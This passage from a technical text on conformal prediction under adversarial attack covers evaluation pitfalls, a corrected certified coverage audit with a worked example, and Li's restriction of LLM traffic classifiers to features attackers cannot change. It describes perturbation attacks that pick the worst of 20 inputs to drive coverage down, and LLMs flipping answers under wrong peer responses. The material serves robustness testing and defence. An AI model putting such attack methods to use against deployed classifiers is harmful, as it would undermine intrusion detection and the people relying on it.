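Li's results show how misleading such a test can be. The system had a 95% coverage target and a threshold calibrated on randomly perturbed traffic from CIC-IDS-2018. One attack used a separate classifier to choose the best of 20 perturbations. It changed 66% to 72% of the correct predictions, yet coverage stayed close to the target. A second attack also tried 20 perturbations, but kept the one that gave the true label the worst score in the target model. It changed only slightly more of the correct predictions, about 80%, but coverage fell to about 87% for a Llama model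 and to between 76% and 79% for a Qwen model. This attack didn't use gradients or the threshold, so a stronger one could probably reduce coverage further.

An attack on a system that adds noise has to average its gradients over many noise draws. Otherwise it finds a perturbation that works for one draw and fails on the next, and the system looks safer than it is.

The test also has to measure region size. When Hu and Su used the cumulative score, coverage on the targeted band barely changed, but only because the regions contained almost all four options on average.

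Average region size can also be misleading. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare two systems on a 1,000-class problem. One returns a single label for half of the inputs and all 1,000 labels for the rest, while the other always returns 100 labels. The second has a smaller average, but only the first is useful. A report should therefore also give the share of regions that are small and how often those regions contain the true label.

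The tester should break results down by class, source and confidence, using groups fixed before the attack, since an attack changes the confidence. The choice of groups can change the conclusion. In Hu and Su's data, wrong peers raised coverage from 13.4% to 23.6% in the tenth of examples with the lowest correct-answer probability, so someone who looked only at that group would have concluded that wrong peers improve coverage. The tenth with the lowest reported confidence is a better choice because an attacker can see that confidence too. Small groups give noisy figures, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points for 50 examples and coverage near 90%.

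Measuring coverage at attack radii well past the certified one is also useful. If coverage drops clearly below the target inside the certified radius, either the code has a bug or an assumption is false. If coverage stays high at a radius where the attacker could replace the whole image, the attack isn't working. Between those radii, the curve shows how quickly coverage falls. A single attack can give a misleading curve, as with the networks of Qian and Xing that had lower coverage under weaker attacks. For each example, the tester should keep the worst perturbation found at any radius up to the current one, so that measured coverage never rises as the radius grows.

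For language models that are shown other models' answers, Hu and Su recommend that, before choosing a model, users measure how often wrong answers from its peers change its own. Across six models, this flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.89 with coverage under pressure on the original two test sets and −0.71 on seven types of task. A model's confidence and accuracy without peers predicted coverage poorly. The ranking carried over between tasks in the right direction in 35 of 42 cases. The test can help users choose between candidates, but six models are too few to establish a safe flip rate.

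### A certified audit of an ordinary region

Testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on coverage under attack. A certified audit gives a lower limit, even for an ordinary region that makes no allowance for attacks. This suits a user who wants small regions and can accept coverage below 90% under attack, as long as the shortfall has a known limit.

Gendler and colleagues derived the original formula as a bound for the ordinary method. In their Theorem 2, the guaranteed coverage is the share of calibration scores at or below q − M.

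For the running example, suppose the scores are smoothed averages, q = 0.62 and r/σ = 0.5. The bound on smoothed scores applies after the transformation Φ⁻¹, so the cut-off is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.62) − 0.5) = Φ(0.31 − 0.5) = 0.42.

If 70 of the 99 calibration scores are at most 0.42, the formula gives 70/100, or 70%.

The 70% is a reasonable estimate, but the theorem doesn't hold as stated. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* explains that the coverage in the theorem is a fixed number, because it is averaged over all calibration sets, while the supposed lower limit changes with the calibration set. If the calibration set happens to contain too many low scores, the limit is too high. The same mistake appears in a result in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*.

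The corrected audit uses m fresh labelled examples that played no part in calibration:

1. Calibrate the ordinary threshold q as usual and keep it fixed.
2. For each audit example, compute a certified upper bound on the true label's score over the perturbation set.
3. Count the examples whose bound is at most q. No permitted attack can remove the true label from their regions.
4. Convert the count into a lower confidence limit with the exact binomial formula.

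With smoothed scores, steps 2 and 3 again amount to counting scores of at most 0.42, though the user also has to allow for sampling error in the averages. The limit from step 4 applies to one radius. To get limits that hold for all radii at once, the user replaces the permitted error probability δ by δ/(2m − 2). The user can then draw the whole curve and pick a radius afterwards. The all-radii theorem requires independent examples and a score that is continuous in the input. With δ = 0.05, about 71% of the audit examples passing gives these limits:

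| Audit examples that pass | Guaranteed coverage, one radius | Guaranteed coverage, all radii |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 99 | 62% | 53% |
| 707 of 1,000 | 68% | 65% |

(The appendix proves the all-radii result for the upper limit on coverage with an extra 1/m, which the main theorem omits. A cautious user could subtract 1/m from the lower limit too, which would turn 53% into 52%.)

These limits apply to the user's deployed threshold, not to an average over calibration sets. The audit also works for a robust region if the user replaces q with the raised threshold, and it then shows what remains guaranteed beyond the certified radius.

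The CIFAR-10 audit used 3,000 calibration images, 5,000 audit images and δ = 0.0001. The limits were higher for a 1-Lipschitz network than for one analysed with CROWN, but the networks themselves differed, so the gap may not be due only to the quality of the bounds. The ImageNet audit used 35,000 audit images, and only the Lipschitz method could handle a problem of that size.

### Scoring only what the attacker cannot change

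The audit's limit rises as M falls, and M is zero if the score does not depend on anything an attacker can change. The clean and perturbed inputs then have the same score for every label, so their regions are identical. Coverage stays at 1 − α or higher even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label.

Li applied this idea to network traffic, using language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to classify a connection from its description as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. An attacker controls some features directly, such as how many packets to send. Other features, such as the packet rate, depend on these, so removing only the controlled features would leave some of their influence in the input. To find the dependent features, Li changed the controlled ones at random eight times per example, recalculated the rest, and removed every feature that changed.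 Five features remained, including the number of packets that came back and the length of the connection.

The test used RT-IoT2022, a 95% target and the attack that picks the worst of 20 perturbations for the target model:

| Features that the model reads | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (three models) | 99.4% to 99.6% | 5% to 12% | 0% to 0.6% |
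| All except directly controlled ones (Llama only) | 94.2% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Only the five unaffected ones (three models) | 85.7% to 92.2% | Same as clean | Same as clean |

With the five features, none of the 180 rounds of attack changed any character of the models' input. This confirms that the software worked as intended, but it provides little evidence about real attackers, because the simulated attack could only change features that the method had removed. Removing those features lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points and increased the average region size from about 0.95 labels to between 1.10 and 1.44.

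Removing only the directly controlled features (the middle row) is a serious alternative. The Llama model then lost between 0.5 and 1 point of coverage under attack, and its accuracy under attack was 93.2%, compared with 85.7% for the same model with five features. A user who needs an exact guarantee has to accept the lower accuracy, but others may prefer the small loss of coverage. Li tested this option on only one model, so the loss could be larger elsewhere.

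The guarantee depends entirely on correctly listing the features that the attacker can't affect. Eight random trials can miss a dependency that appears only under unusual changes. The list of controlled features may also be wrong, since an attacker could probably lengthen a connection by sending packets more slowly, or change how many packets come back by sending different requests. The results come from a single dataset. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a system that uses all the features for most inputs and switches to the restricted set for a few.
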